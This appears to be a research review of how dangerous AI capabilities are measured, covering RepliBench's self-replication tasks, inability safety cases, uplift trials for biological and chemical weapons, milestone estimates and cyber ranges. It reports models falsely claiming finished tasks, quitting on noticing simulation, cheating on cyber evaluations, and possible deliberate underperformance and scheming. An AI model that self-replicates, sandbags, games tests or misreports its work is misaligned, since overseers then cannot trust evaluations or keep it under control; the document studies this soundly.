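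In a bottleneck assessment, these tests can no longer rule out much. However, the experts' low scores make the expert baseline harder to interpret. The experts failed more than half of the questions, so matching them does not show reliable performance, and they might have done better with more time, stronger incentives or other resources. AISI also uses AI models to grade the answers, and it is still working on how to validate those graders. Even a reliable result would show only that a model gives better written advice than an expert. Trials with participants are needed to test whether a novice could follow that advice in the laboratory.

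### Testing the parts of self-replication

A third kind of proxy tests the parts of a long process, such as self-replication, in which an AI agent copies itself to other computers and keeps running outside human control. To build *RepliBench*, AISI adapted fault tree analysis, an engineering method that starts from an unwanted event and works back to what would have to happen first. AISI concluded that an agent would need to obtain its own weights, deploy them on new computers, acquire money or computing power, and maintain its access without humans regaining control. It then divided these abilities into smaller ones it could test. *RepliBench* has 86 tasks in 20 families, which AISI ran in isolated environments, using simulated versions of outside services where possible.

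In the first results, from spring 2025, the best model was Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet. It scored above 50% in 15 of the 20 families, and in 9 of them on the hardest versions of the tasks. The measure was pass@10, the chance that at least one of ten attempts succeeds. If attempts are independent and each succeeds with probability $p$, then

$$\text{pass@10} = 1-(1-p)^{10},$$

which reaches 50% when $p$ is only about 6.7%. Pass@10 is a sensible measure for ruling out an ability, because it gives credit to a model that succeeds only occasionally. It says much less about whether a model could get through several tasks in a row.

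Later results cover 11 of the 20 families. The best model of early 2023 succeeded less than 5% of the time, and by summer 2025 two models had passed 60%. They did best at obtaining money and computing power, and worse at deploying copies and keeping them running.

### The inability argument

Developers can use results like these in a safety case, a structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular use. Industries such as aviation and nuclear energy have long used safety cases. The simplest kind for an AI model is the inability argument. *Safety cases for frontier AI* (2024) describes it as the argument that the risk is acceptable because the system could not cause serious harm even if it tried. The argument does not depend on safeguards, so it still holds if someone removes them.

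Suppose $D$ means that a model can do the dangerous task, $C$ that it has an ability the task requires, and $P$ that it can pass an easier proxy for that ability. Then

$$D \Rightarrow C \Rightarrow P, \qquad\text{so}\qquad \neg P \Rightarrow \neg D.$$

If a dangerous task requires a skill, and any model with that skill would pass the proxy test, then a model that fails the test cannot do the task. Either assumption can be false in practice. AISI states its conclusion for RepliBench with some caution: "if models can't perform all these tasks, they likely can't autonomously replicate".

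The dangerous task may not require the ability being tested. In the first RepliBench results, models failed completely at a simulated identity check of the kind that banks use, which AISI expected to be a significant barrier to using financial services without human help. But an agent that breaks into somebody else's computer doesn't need to pay for one, and *Language Models Can Autonomously Hack and Self-Replicate* (2026) reports an end-to-end demonstration of replication this way. This is why it matters that AISI limited its claim to the model of replication it was considering.

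Goemans and colleagues try to avoid missing a route by testing the easiest ones, since a model that can't help a novice with the simplest harmful attack is unlikely to help with harder ones. They accept that nobody can list attacks of a kind that has never occurred. For those, their template relies on monitoring after release and on revising the safety case when something new appears.

The proxy may also be as hard as the real task, or harder. Capture-the-flag exercises are usually easier than an attack on a company because they have a known solution and no defenders. But some real systems are less secure than the exercises, so a model that fails the exercises might still break into those systems. Evaluators judge difficulty mostly by how people perform, and models can be good at different things than people are.

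A model may fail a test despite having the ability it measures. In the RepliBench runs, AISI saw models report that they had finished a task when they had done nothing, stop early despite instructions, and refuse to continue after noticing that the environment was simulated. Evaluators can infer little about ability from such failures. An attacker could also combine two models with complementary strengths, so neither model's failure alone would rule out the attack.

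Google DeepMind made a safety case that its model could not scheme, meaning pursue hidden goals while deceiving the people who oversee it. The company argued that the model lacked two abilities that scheming would require, awareness of its own situation and enough stealth to escape notice. *Lessons from External Review of DeepMind's Scheming Inability Safety Case* (2026) objects that the tests of situational awareness were narrow, that the stealth tests were less independent of each other than their number suggested, and that the company had not shown that the model wasn't deliberately underperforming. It concludes that behavioural tests alone cannot give enough assurance for a high-stakes decision to deploy a model.

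*Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (2026) lists further weaknesses in a later safety case that builds on Google DeepMind's. The stealth tests were deliberately less realistic than the situation of concern, and they did not separate stealth from other abilities. The human baselines were noisy, and the comparison with the model was reversed on two of five tasks. These weaknesses matter less because the later case relies mainly on controls and other safeguards. According to the paper, there is good reason to remove the inability argument.

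These objections have less force when a model is far from dangerous. If it fails several different, easy tests after a serious effort to draw out its abilities, all of the tests would have to be misleading for the model to be above the threshold. The argument becomes fragile when it depends on the model failing a single hard test.

### What a pass leaves open

The formula above does not let us infer $D$ from $P$. A model may have every component ability and still fail to combine them. AISI saw this when it tested models on designing plasmids, circular pieces of DNA with many ordinary uses in biotechnology. Models could find the sequences they needed in online databases but struggled to complete a design, for example because they joined the sequences in the wrong order. Similarly, the RepliBench tasks are simplified versions of steps that a self-replicating agent would have to carry out in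 sequence while avoiding detection.

Passing a test does not always show that a model has the ability being tested. In July 2026, AISI reported that it had found cheating in all of its cyber capability evaluations. A model that passes by using a shortcut in the test environment has not shown that it could do the same work without it.

Open Philanthropy, a grant-making organisation, offered funding in early 2025 for tests that could show a danger is present. It accepted that separate subtasks help distinguish between weak models, but it wanted a high score to require a model to identify the subtasks itself and chain them together without supervision. Tests of multi-step cyber attacks come closer to this standard than any set of questions does.

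### Saturation

A proxy test can support the argument that a model lacks a dangerous capability only while the model fails the test. As models improve, the test eventually saturates, meaning that scores are so high that it no longer distinguishes between models. The developer can then no longer use the test as evidence that its model is safe, although a high score doesn't show that the model is dangerous. Anthropic has used the term "zone of ambiguity" for this position, in which a model has passed the old tests but has not been shown to be over the threshold.

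Models can saturate these tests quickly. On GPQA Diamond, a set of unpublished PhD-level science questions, the best model score was 56% before OpenAI's o3 reached 87.7%, according to Open Philanthropy. Experts with PhDs scored 69.7%.

By early 2026 the problem also affected the tests that developers and evaluators used to estimate the upper limits of a model's abilities. Claude Opus 4.6, an Anthropic model, completed more than 80% of the tasks in the suite that METR uses to measure time horizon, the length of task that a model can complete with a given success rate. Frontier models could reliably do all but about a dozen of the tasks. METR estimated the model's horizon at a 50% success rate to be about 12 hours, with an upper confidence limit of 60 hours. Because so few difficult tasks remained, METR could not say with any precision what the model was unable to do.

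The same model also reached the top of the tests that Anthropic had used to show that earlier models were below a higher threshold for AI research. The company instead asked 16 of its researchers whether the model could fully replace an entry-level researcher working remotely, and they said no. These researchers knew the work well, but outsiders have less reason to trust a survey of a developer's own staff than a test the model clearly failed.

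Harder tests would restore the argument for a time, but they are increasingly expensive. If METR added 50 tasks of 32 hours each and had two people attempt each one, it would need 3,200 hours of specialist work, which could easily cost more than a million dollars. Models might also saturate the new tests before anyone had finished building them. In weapons and cybersecurity, making a proxy harder also generally means making it more like the dangerous task, which makes it less safe to write, run or publish.

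### Checking a proxy against its target

All of these uses depend on performance on the proxy tracking performance on the dangerous task. Li and colleagues made one of the few direct attempts to check this. They had removed 122 biology questions from WMDP because the content was too sensitive, and they used these as a private test. They ran two open models on the public and private biology questions, before and after unlearning, a form of training meant to erase chosen knowledge. On the public questions, one model's accuracy fell from 65.5% to 29.3% and the other's from 76.3% to 30.9%. Accuracy on the private questions was similar to accuracy on the public ones both before and after unlearning.

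The result supports using the public questions as a stand-in for more sensitive questions of the same kind. This support is limited, because the unlearning method also cut the first model's score on ordinary virology questions from 52% to 23%. A broad loss of knowledge about viruses would lower scores on both sets of questions, even if the public questions were a poor match for the private ones. Neither set measures whether a model could help someone carry out an attack.

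Evaluators can check a proxy test against physical results to see how well it tracks the capability of concern. AISI uses a ten-point scale to score the feasibility of laboratory instructions written by models, and it has tested selected instructions in a real laboratory to see whether the scores are accurate. The Frontier Model Forum similarly suggests using threat simulations to learn which scores on a bottleneck test correspond to real ability. Each simulation could then help developers interpret many cheaper tests, at least until models change so much that the scores no longer correspond to ability in the same way.

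Vaccaro, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Human-AI Safety*, propose a more formal method. In their example, experts rate every task on 18 features, such as its complexity, the knowledge of biology it requires and how easily others could detect it. If $v_{ik}$ is the rating of task $i$ on feature $k$, and $w_k$ is the weight of that feature, the similarity of tasks $i$ and $j$ is

$$S(i,j)=\frac{\sum_k w_k v_{ik}v_{jk}}{\left|\sum_k w_k v_{ik}\right|\left|\sum_k w_k v_{jk}\right|}.$$

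Researchers would measure uplift on many pairs of proxy and target tasks, and count a proxy as valid if it predicted uplift on the target well enough. They would then fit a curve that gives the probability of a valid proxy at each level of similarity:

$$P(\text{valid}\mid S)=\frac{1}{1+e^{-(\beta_0+\beta_1 S)}}.$$

The proposal contains two different standards for "well enough". In the main text, the proxy must achieve an $R^2$ above 0.25 on new data, which could leave almost three quarters of the variation in the results unexplained. In the appendix, the minimum is a correlation of 0.25, which corresponds to an $R^2$ of about 0.06 in a simple linear relationship. The stricter standard may be acceptable in behavioural research, but even that is a weak basis for deciding that a model is safe to release.

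Vaccaro and colleagues' worked example uses hypothetical numbers. A similarity of 0.78, with $\beta_0=0.75$ and $\beta_1=1.59$, gives an 88% chance that the proxy is valid. With the same $\beta_0$ and $\beta_1$, a proxy with a similarity of zero would still have a 68% chance. The similarity score also depends on the scale of the weights. Doubling every weight halves the score, so researchers would have to fix the weights before they could compare results. Vaccaro and colleagues present the features and weights as a starting point that needs testing.

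Better data could settle those details, but researchers still couldn't measure uplift on the dangerous task itself. Vaccaro and colleagues propose first establishing that a proxy predicts performance on tasks similar to it, and only then extending the findings to the dangerous task, which is less similar. A proxy that passed this check would deserve more confidence than one based on expert opinion alone, but applying its results to the dangerous task would still be an extrapolation.

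## Trials that measure how much a model helps people

Thresholds for biological and chemical weapons mostly concern what people could do with a model's help. Uplift trials measure that help directly, but on a safe substitute for the dangerous task. In the standard design, organisers randomly assign volunteers to work either with a model or with ordinary tools such as a search engine. Everyone attempts the same task, and experts score the results, ideally without knowing who had the model. Because assignment is random, a difference between the groups that is too large to be luck probably comes from the model.

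The result depends on which ordinary tools the model is compared with. Anthropic argues for comparing a model with the most easily accessible alternative, which it takes to be the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues recommend adding a third condition in which the model does the task alone. Without it, an evaluator can't tell whether people improved on the model's answers, copied them or made them worse. A model can also mislead people. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* (2026) avoids "uplift" as its main term because the word implies an improvement that the evidence doesn't always support.

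### Absolute and relative uplift

Absolute uplift is the difference between the two groups' scores, and relative uplift is their ratio. If people with the model score $s_M$ and people without it score $s_C$, then

$$\text{absolute uplift} = s_M - s_C, \qquad \text{relative uplift} = \frac{s_M}{s_C}.$$

In a trial of Claude Opus 4 that Anthropic published in May 2025, the control group scored 25% and the assisted group 63%, an absolute uplift of 38 percentage points and a relative uplift of about 2.5. Zhang, Knight and colleagues (2026), in *LLM Novice Uplift on Dual-Use, In Silico Biology Tasks*, gave novices biology problems to solve on a computer. Access to models raised their accuracy from about 5% to about 17%, an absolute uplift of about 12 points and a relative uplift of roughly 3.4. The Opus 4 trial therefore found the larger absolute uplift but the smaller relative uplift.

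Zhang and colleagues' headline figure of 4.16 (95% interval 2.63 to 6.87) is an odds ratio, although they describe it as how many times more accurate the novices became. Odds are the chance of success divided by the chance of failure, so going from 5% to 17% multiplies them by nearly four. Whenever a model helps, the odds ratio is larger than the relative uplift, so a reader who confuses the two will overestimate the help.

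Relative uplift is unstable when the control group scores close to zero, and it has no finite value when that score is exactly zero. Vaccaro and colleagues would treat an infinite ratio as a sign that the model has enabled someone to do a task they couldn't do before. A small trial in Reflection AI's *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) illustrates the instability near zero. Twenty people without science backgrounds had five hours to write a plan for recreating a known pandemic virus. Ten used Beam, Reflection's new model, and ten used Kimi K3, a Chinese model. The Kimi group averaged 6.6 points and the Beam group 0.4, a ratio of more than 16. But 17 of the 20 people scored zero, and one Kimi user scored 56. Without that person, the Kimi average would have been about 1.1.

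Reflection AI concluded that neither model gives novices material uplift, but the trial lacked the group with neither model needed to support that conclusion. If a new model is compared only with an existing one, a series of small improvements could each look harmless. The outlier may be the most important result, because a threshold about novices causing a catastrophe concerns the rare person who succeeds. With 20 participants, the trial can't show whether that person's score was due to the model, ability or luck.

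### Trials of written plans

Most trials have used written tasks, which are cheaper and safer than laboratory work. In a 2024 study, OpenAI gave 100 people research tasks related to creating biological threats, with 25 people in each condition, and compared those who had GPT-4 and the internet with those who had only the internet. Vaccaro and colleagues list the relative uplift as 1.15, which was not statistically significant. They list 0.94 for a study by RAND, a research organisation, in which 15 teams planned biological attacks. Both results were somewhat reassuring about the models of the time, but studies this small could have missed a substantial effect.

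Other developers were slow to take up the method. The Future of Life Institute's *Human uplift trials* (2025) covers seven developers and reports a trial by only one of them, Anthropic. In its trial of Opus 4, Anthropic gave groups of 8 to 10 people up to two days to draft a plan for acquiring a biological weapon. The assisted groups used models without safeguards, and the consulting firm Deloitte graded the plans. Anthropic reported scores of 25% for the unassisted group and 63% for the group using Opus 4, each plus or minus 13 points, for a relative uplift of 2.53. People using Claude Sonnet 4, a less capable model, scored 42%, for a relative uplift of 1.70. Every participant made critical errors.

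Amazon has since run a much larger trial of an unreleased model, described in *A Threshold Exceedance Framework for CBRN Uplift Evaluation in Frontier Language Models* (Gupta, Mohanty and colleagues, 2026). The 527 participants had limited training and planned chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear attacks. One group had the model from the start, and another had only internet search. A third group planned without the model, then revised the plan with it. Experts who didn't know which plans involved the model rated each plan four to six times.

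Gupta and colleagues decided beforehand what would count as material uplift. On at least one measure, the model had to produce a statistically significant improvement of 10% or more of the scale, both for people writing a new plan and for people revising an old one. Only the radiological plans met this standard. Amazon then added safeguards, and the model fell below the standard when retested.

The chemistry results show why a control group is needed. Experts rated the model's instruction as expert-level or better in 69% of the chemical cases and 68% of the radiological ones, but in chemistry the model provided no material uplift over the control group. A model can give expert-level advice without helping people plan much better than they could with a search engine.

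Amazon's standard protects against false alarms more than against missed dangers. It includes a strict correction for multiple comparisons, and an improvement that appears only in new plans doesn't count. Vaccaro and colleagues argue for the opposite priority, because overlooking a dangerous model is worse than investigating a safe one. It is also unclear how 10% of a rating scale relates to any increase in harm.

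In Anthropic's April 2026 trial of Claude Mythos Preview, biologists with PhD-level training but no weapons expertise had 16 hours to write a protocol for recovering a known virus. Graders checked each protocol for 18 possible errors, any one of which would make the procedure fail. The twelve people who used Mythos Preview averaged 4.3 errors, against 6.6 for the ten who used an earlier model, Opus 4.6. Anthropic had set an average below 1.8 as the threshold for notable capability, and even the best protocol had two errors.

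An error count shows the remaining distance to a threshold more concretely than a ratio does, but the last errors may be the hardest to remove. Error counts are also noisy. In an earlier trial with a longer deadline, people using the older Opus 4.5 averaged 5.6 errors, fewer than those who later used Opus 4.6. Mythos Preview working alone averaged 4.0 errors over five runs, so the biologists may have added little.

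### Turning uplift into a distance from a threshold

In a published threat analysis for Opus 4, Anthropic estimated that a relative uplift of 2.8 or less would keep the risk acceptable, while 5 or more, or a "raw uplift" of at least 0.8, would create significant additional risk. Opus 4's relative uplift was 2.53, within the acceptable range, but Anthropic judged this too close to rule out that the model had reached the capability threshold, and applied stronger safeguards as a precaution.

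That caution was reasonable because the groups were small. With a control score of 25%, a relative uplift of 2.8 corresponds to an assisted score of 70%. Opus 4's users scored 63%, and the seven-point gap is well within that score's 13-point margin of error. The control group's score was just as uncertain.

If the control group scores 25%, even a perfect score in the assisted group gives a relative uplift of only 4 and a raw uplift of 0.75, assuming that raw uplift means the difference in scores. Both are below the upper limits, so by Anthropic's own figures the trial could help rule the threshold out but couldn't rule it in. Yet Anthropic says rule-in evaluations are the ones that typically involve human uplift trials.

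The conversion also assumes that a better score on a written plan means a greater chance of carrying out a real attack. Anthropic was unsure how uplift in a trial translates to the real world and based its best estimates on a probabilistic model. It acknowledged that written trials are much weaker proxies for real attacks, but to be conservative it applied a similar limit to the written trial.

A fixed limit on relative uplift makes sense only if the ratio doesn't depend too much on how evaluators measure it. Figures in a table by Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that it might, although they favour the ratio partly because it has no units and so allows comparison between tasks. The table lists a relative uplift of 2.1 from the original report on Claude Sonnet 3.7, but only 1.5 from the later report, for which Deloitte had updated the scoring rubric. That drop is about twice the gap between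 the limit of 2.8 and Opus 4's score of 2.5 on the acquisition plan. Opus 4 also scored 1.82 on a later task about reconstructing a virus. Evaluators therefore need to fix the task, rubric and control group before they can tell how far a model is from a limit of 2.8.

### From written plans to laboratory work

Good instructions are of limited use to someone who can't carry them out, so Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested whether models help with the practical work. In the summer of 2025, they randomly assigned 153 novices to use either the internet alone or the internet and leading models from Anthropic, Google and OpenAI, without the usual safety filters. The novices worked without human guidance in a real laboratory for eight weeks, in 39 four-hour sessions. Their five tasks used harmless materials but together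 modelled the process of producing a virus from its genetic sequence. The staff who assessed the samples didn't know which group each came from.

The main measure was whether participants completed a core sequence of three tasks. Four of the 77 people with models did so (5.2%), as did five of the 76 without (6.6%). The relative uplift was 0.79, with a 95% interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the data are compatible with models cutting the success rate to about a quarter or more than doubling it.

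Hong and colleagues had planned for success rates of about 19% without models and 40% with them. Because so few people succeeded, the trial had only about a 36% chance of detecting a doubling of the odds. The lack of a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the models didn't help.

The researchers recovered some of the lost information by tracking 22 smaller steps, and the group with models was ahead at 21 of them. On the cell-growing task, 68.8% succeeded with models and 55.3% without, a difference just short of statistical significance. In an analysis added after the fact, the researchers pooled all five tasks and estimated relative uplift on a typical task at 1.42, with a 95% interval from 0.74 to 2.62. The models probably gave a modest benefit, though the interval is also consistent with no benefit.

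Studies of written and computer-based work with similar models found much larger effects. AISI found that non-experts with a model had 4.7 times the odds of writing a feasible protocol for recovering a virus, according to *Substantive Frontier Model Evaluation for Beginners*, a guide from the Center for Strategic and International Studies. Zhang and colleagues found their large uplift with many of the same models that the laboratory participants used.

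The contrast suggests that written trials overstate how much models help in the laboratory, at least for novices. However, the tasks and people differed, which weakens the comparison. Ten of Zhang and colleagues' 57 participants did all the short written questions, and the researchers alternated those ten between conditions instead of assigning them at random. Hong and colleagues still offer a plausible explanation for a real gap, which is that people may learn manual techniques more easily by watching them. Both of their groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single model.

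The volunteers may also have used the models badly. In the laboratory trial, 40% of those with models never uploaded an image for analysis, and in Zhang and colleagues' study the models alone often outscored the novices using them. More skilled users might therefore gain more. However, Hong and colleagues found no sign that heavier use of the models led to more success at growing cells.

Volunteers differ from attackers in ways that could bias a trial in either direction. The laboratory participants couldn't study the tasks outside their sessions, and an attacker might spend far longer than eight weeks. But the organisers gave the participants a laboratory and materials. The trial's results therefore don't set an upper or a lower limit on what an attacker could achieve.

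### Why uplift depends on who receives the help

CSIS compares each would-be attacker to someone climbing a ladder towards a gate, the point at which a particular harm becomes feasible for that attacker. The rungs are resources such as expertise, money, equipment and materials. Each attacker starts with some of these, and a model adds others. A model may supply all that a well-equipped group still needs if the group lacks only one kind of knowledge, but a novice who gains a sound protocol is still far from the gate without a laboratory.

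An uplift trial measures how much a model adds to people's abilities, but the distance to a threshold also depends on what they still can't do. The same uplift could make one person dangerous but not another. A developer therefore has to recruit people who resemble the attackers its threshold describes. Trials with novices are relevant to Anthropic's lower threshold for chemical and biological weapons but provide little evidence about its higher one, which concerns well-funded teams.

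In June 2026, Anthropic published results for Claude Mythos 5 that bear more closely on the higher threshold. It paired each of six PhD-level biologists with an expert in using language models and gave them a research problem about protecting crops from disease. Three of the biologists specialized in plant disease and three were generalists. Two of the generalist teams outperformed all three specialist teams, and Anthropic took this as a sign that access to the model had removed the specialists' advantage. If the teams had been evenly matched, generalists would have taken the top two places only one time in five, so the result is some evidence against a large remaining advantage. But no team worked without the model, so there was no way to measure how large the specialists' advantage was to begin with.

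How much a model helps may also depend on the user. In chemistry, Anthropic found that the model provided more capability to users who had more expertise and were better at drawing out its abilities. Hong and colleagues found no such relationship with prior biology experience on the cell-growing task, but everyone in their trial was close to a beginner. An average across novices could therefore underestimate how much the same model would help an expert who was already close to being able to do the dangerous task.

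### When the results arrive too late

The laboratory trial ended on 22 August 2025, and Hong and colleagues published the results the following February. Participants used models such as Claude Opus 4 and OpenAI's o3 for most of the trial, and got access to GPT-5 only in August. In February 2026, Anthropic wrote that such studies take so long that more powerful models are available by the time they finish. Shorter trials don't avoid the problem entirely. Anthropic's trials of Mythos Preview took longer than automated tests, so it ran them on an earlier version of the model and relied on the automated tests to argue that the released version was similar.

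The delay weakens reassuring results more than alarming ones. If a trial finds substantial uplift, later models of similar design will probably help at least as much unless safeguards prevent it, but the next model may provide substantial uplift even after a trial that found little.

Vaccaro and colleagues propose estimating the uplift of new models from their scores on ordinary benchmarks. If $B_1, \ldots, B_n$ are those scores, the forecast has the form

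$$U \sim \beta_1 B_1 + \beta_2 B_2 + \cdots + \beta_n B_n,$$

where researchers would estimate the weights $\beta_i$ from earlier trials. Developers would then save human trials for spot checks and for models whose predicted uplift passed a set level. This would be much faster, but it needs many comparable trials to estimate the weights. Of the nine evaluations that Vaccaro and colleagues tabulate, four have no published ratio, and the rest differ in their tasks and scoring.

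## Scoring partial progress on long tasks

Uplift trials suit thresholds based on how much a model helps people, but other thresholds concern whether a model can complete a long task alone, such as breaking into a company's network and taking control of it. A model can fail such a task in every test and still be close to succeeding, so evaluators try to score partial progress. In partial-task elicitation, they test separate stages of the task, or let the model attempt all of it with some help, and then estimate how likely it is to finish unaided.

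### When a model almost never finishes

In *Evaluating Frontier Models for Dangerous Capabilities* (2024), Phuong and colleagues at Google DeepMind set out several ways to estimate the chance that a model completes a task. The simplest, which they call the end-to-end method, is to run the whole task $N$ times and count the successes. If $X_i$ is 1 when run $i$ succeeds and 0 when it fails, the estimate is

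$$\hat{p} = \frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N} X_i.$$

This estimate is correct on average, but it is of little use when success is rare. *Analyzing Probabilistic Methods for Evaluating Agent Capabilities* (Højmark, Pimpale and colleagues, 2024) notes that a model that succeeds with probability $p$ needs an average of $1/p$ attempts to succeed once. If it succeeds once in a thousand attempts, an evaluator would have to run about a thousand, and each attempt at a long task can take hours.

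A handful of runs also can't reliably distinguish models with very different success rates. In a ten-run test, a model that succeeds once in a thousand attempts has about a 99% chance of failing every run, and one that succeeds once in twenty has about a 60% chance. An attacker who made twenty attempts with the second model would expect one success, yet its test result would probably be the same as that of a model that can't do the task at all.

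### Multiplying the stages

When complete successes are too rare to count, Phuong and colleagues divide the task into milestones that the model must pass in a fixed order. They start the model several times at the beginning of each stage, with the earlier stages already completed by means of a solution that a person has written. If $M_i$ stands for passing milestone $i$ of $n$, the chance of completing the task $T$ is

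$$P(T) = P(M_1)\prod_{i=1}^{n-1} P(M_{i+1}\mid M_i).$$

The milestone method combines results on the parts of a task into a probability of finishing it, which component tests such as RepliBench don't do. It also gets more information from each run. Suppose a task has two stages and the model passes each 10% of the time, so that it completes the whole task 1% of the time. A hundred full runs would have a 37% chance of producing no successes, and the estimated success rate would have a standard deviation of about 1 percentage point, as large as the success rate itself. With a hundred runs at each stage, the product of the two measured pass rates would have a standard deviation of about 0.43 points. Højmark and colleagues prove that the product never varies more than the direct estimate with the same number of samples, provided that each milestone is necessary to complete the task.

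The method can yield very small numbers, as one of the paper's own results shows. Phuong and colleagues gave two Google models, Gemini 1.0 Pro and Ultra, a task called "Implement paper" with four milestones. Both models failed every milestone in all ten unguided runs. According to *Clean Sheets and Checkpoints* (Yanambaka Venkata, McBride and colleagues, 2026), the reported upper limit on the chance that one complete attempt succeeds was below 1 in 2,700.

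Phuong and colleagues used Bayesian statistics to calculate that limit from the forty failures. They assumed that before testing, every success rate between 0 and 1 was equally likely at each milestone. After ten failures at a milestone, the average estimate of its success rate is 1 in 12, and the product of the four estimates is about 1 in 21,000. The limit of 1 in 2,700 is higher because it allows for uncertainty. Given the assumptions, there is a 97.5% probability that the true chance is below it.

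By the same rule, forty failures at the whole task would give an upper limit of 8.6%, or about 1 in 12. Nearly all of the method's apparent precision therefore comes from the multiplication, and so depends on how many stages the evaluator chooses. If an evaluator spread the forty failures over eight stages, with five at each, the average estimate would drop from about 1 in 21,000 to about 1 in 5.8 million. Some of that drop is justified, since failing at smaller and presumably easier stages suggests a weaker model. But the formula ignores how hard the stages are, so an evaluator can get a more reassuring number partly by dividing the task into more stages.

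### Measuring help in bits

If a model can't get through the milestones, Phuong and colleagues bring in a human expert. Each time the model has to act, the evaluators sample N possible outputs and rank them by the probability the model assigned to them. The expert reads down the list and picks the first one that looks likely to make progress, and the model continues from there. They call the method "expert best-of-N".

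The further down the list the expert has to go, the more help the model has received. Choosing the output in position $i$ counts as

$$\log_2\big(i(i+1)\big)$$

bits of help, so the first output costs 1 bit, the second about 2.6 and the third about 3.6. Each bit halves the estimated chance that the model would have managed alone. If the expert makes $k$ choices, at positions $i_1, \ldots, i_k$, the estimate for the whole task is

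$$P(T) \approx \prod_{j=1}^{k} \frac{1}{i_j(i_j+1)}.$$

A count of bits is an appealing measure of distance because it is continuous, works for tasks that don't divide neatly into milestones, and should fall as models improve. The expert's guidance also gets the model to later parts of the task that it would rarely reach alone, so evaluators can see what else it can do. The method takes a lot of expert time, because the expert has to read several outputs at every step.

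However, the formula has a flaw that is easiest to see with a capable model. Suppose a task takes ten steps and the model's first output is good enough every time. The expert only approves each output, but the formula still counts 10 bits of help and puts the model's chance of success at 1 in 1,024. The count therefore grows with the length of the task even when the model needs no help. Højmark and colleagues attribute this to the weight given to each choice, which should be close to 1 when nearly every possible output would make progress, but the formula limits it to one half at most.

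### A check against known success rates

Højmark and colleagues tested both methods on ten harmless tasks, most of them from GAIA, a benchmark for AI assistants. The models had to use a computer terminal, run Python programs and solve problems in logic and mathematics. The researchers chose tasks that OpenAI's GPT-4o, or the weaker GPT-3.5-turbo, could complete at least some of the time. They could then run each full task and each milestone 100 times, and compare the milestone estimate with the success rate measured directly.

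The milestone method's accuracy depended on the definition of success. Under the strict rule, a full run succeeded only if the model submitted the right answer at every milestone, in order, and at the end. Only one of the ten true success rates fell outside the 97.5% interval around the milestone estimate. Under the second rule, only the final answer mattered. The milestone estimates were then consistently too low, and seven of the ten true rates fell outside the intervals.

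The difference arose because models sometimes reached the right answer without following the listed steps. They could complete stages in a different order or take a route that nobody had listed. Multiplying the success rates of the stages gives the chance of finishing by one particular route, which can't exceed the chance of finishing by any route. Højmark and colleagues had deliberately picked tasks in which each step depended on the one before, and they expect the bias to be greater in messier work, such as fixing a large program with several faults. An attack on a company network is surely messy in this sense, and an attacker cares only about the outcome.

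The method's low variance can therefore mislead as well as help. More runs narrow the interval around the wrong figure, and the error is in the dangerous direction because a developer would conclude that its model was further from a capability threshold than it was.

Prepared starting points can wrongly raise or lower a model's score. A model that begins the third stage from a tidy human solution may do better than it would have after its own untidy work on the first two, or it may do worse because it has to continue from work it didn't do. Højmark and colleagues avoided much of this error by starting later stages from the model's own successful runs, but that isn't possible when the model has never passed the earlier stage.

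Expert best-of-N did worse than the milestone method. On the same ten tasks, its estimates were too low every time and had little relation to the true success rates. Højmark and colleagues judged it unreliable for decisions about safety and suggested that evaluators borrow from the statistical literature on rare events.

Their experiment was unavoidably limited to success rates that a hundred runs can measure, whereas the methods are meant for rates far too low to measure that way. Nobody has shown how large the bias is at a rate of 1 in 2,700, and it would be rash to assume that it is smaller there.

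### What a failed attempt costs an attacker

The figure of 1 in 2,700 is also for a single complete attempt, but an attacker can keep trying. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues used the same record of forty failures to ask how many attempts an attacker could make before the chance of completing the task might exceed 1%. They required 97.5% confidence and counted each try at one milestone as an attempt.

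The answer depends on how much progress a failure destroys. Let $p$ be the chance of passing any one milestone, $k$ the number of milestones and $B$ the number of attempts. If every failure sends the model back to the beginning, it needs an unbroken run of successes, and for small $p$ the chance of completing the task is roughly

$$B\,p^{k}.$$

If the model instead keeps every milestone it has passed, a failure costs it only the one attempt, and the chance is roughly

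$$\frac{(Bp)^{k}}{k!}.$$

The first expression grows in proportion to the number of attempts, while the second, with four milestones, grows with the fourth power of that number. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues found that the record covers at least 169 attempts if failures erase all progress (185 by a more exact, computer-assisted calculation). If the model keeps its progress, the record covers 10 attempts. Real attacks could resemble either case. An intruder who has stolen a password can usually keep using it after the next step fails, but may lose everything if that failure sets off an alarm.

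Even these figures hold only if the milestones are the only route, and if the model's chance of passing each one in real use never exceeds its chance in the test, whatever happened at earlier milestones. The second condition can fail when success at two stages depends on the same hidden fact, such as whether the model knows a certain piece of software. If that fact is true with probability $r$, the model completes the task with probability $r$, but multiplying the two stages' pass rates gives $r^2$, which understates the danger. Yanambaka Venkata and colleagues make clear that the tests can't show whether this condition holds.

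### Counting steps on "The Last Ones"

The fullest public record of partial progress comes from AISI's cyber ranges, which are simulated computer networks where a model attempts an entire multi-step attack. AISI counts how many steps the model completes, rather than trying to estimate a tiny probability of success.

"The Last Ones" simulates an attack on a company network of about 20 machines in four sections. The attack has 32 sequential steps, from exploring the network to full takeover, and AISI estimates that a human expert would need 20 hours to complete them. The model starts with access to the network, so the simulation doesn't test whether the model could break in from outside. AISI plots the average number of steps completed against the number of tokens used (the fragments of text that a model reads and writes), up to 100 million per run. The chart also shows the best and worst runs,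 and names some steps as milestones only to mark significant points in the attack.

In April 2026, Anthropic's Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to finish the range, according to AISI's *Our evaluation of Claude Mythos Preview’s cyber capabilities*. It finished in 3 of 10 runs and averaged 22 steps. The next best model, Claude Opus 4.6, averaged 16. Opus 4.5, released about three months before Opus 4.6, probably reached about step 11. That figure is an inference from AISI's July report *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*, which found that the Chinese model GLM-5.2 got as far as Opus 4.5 and stalled after step 11.

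Average scores can hide completed runs because individual runs differ so much. The three models averaged about 11, 16 and 22 of the 32 steps, but the third, Mythos Preview, had already finished the task in some runs. If three of its ten runs reached step 32 and its overall average was 22, the other seven must have averaged about 18 steps, barely further than Opus 4.6. The newer model differed mainly in that some of its runs got past the point where most runs stopped and continued to the end.

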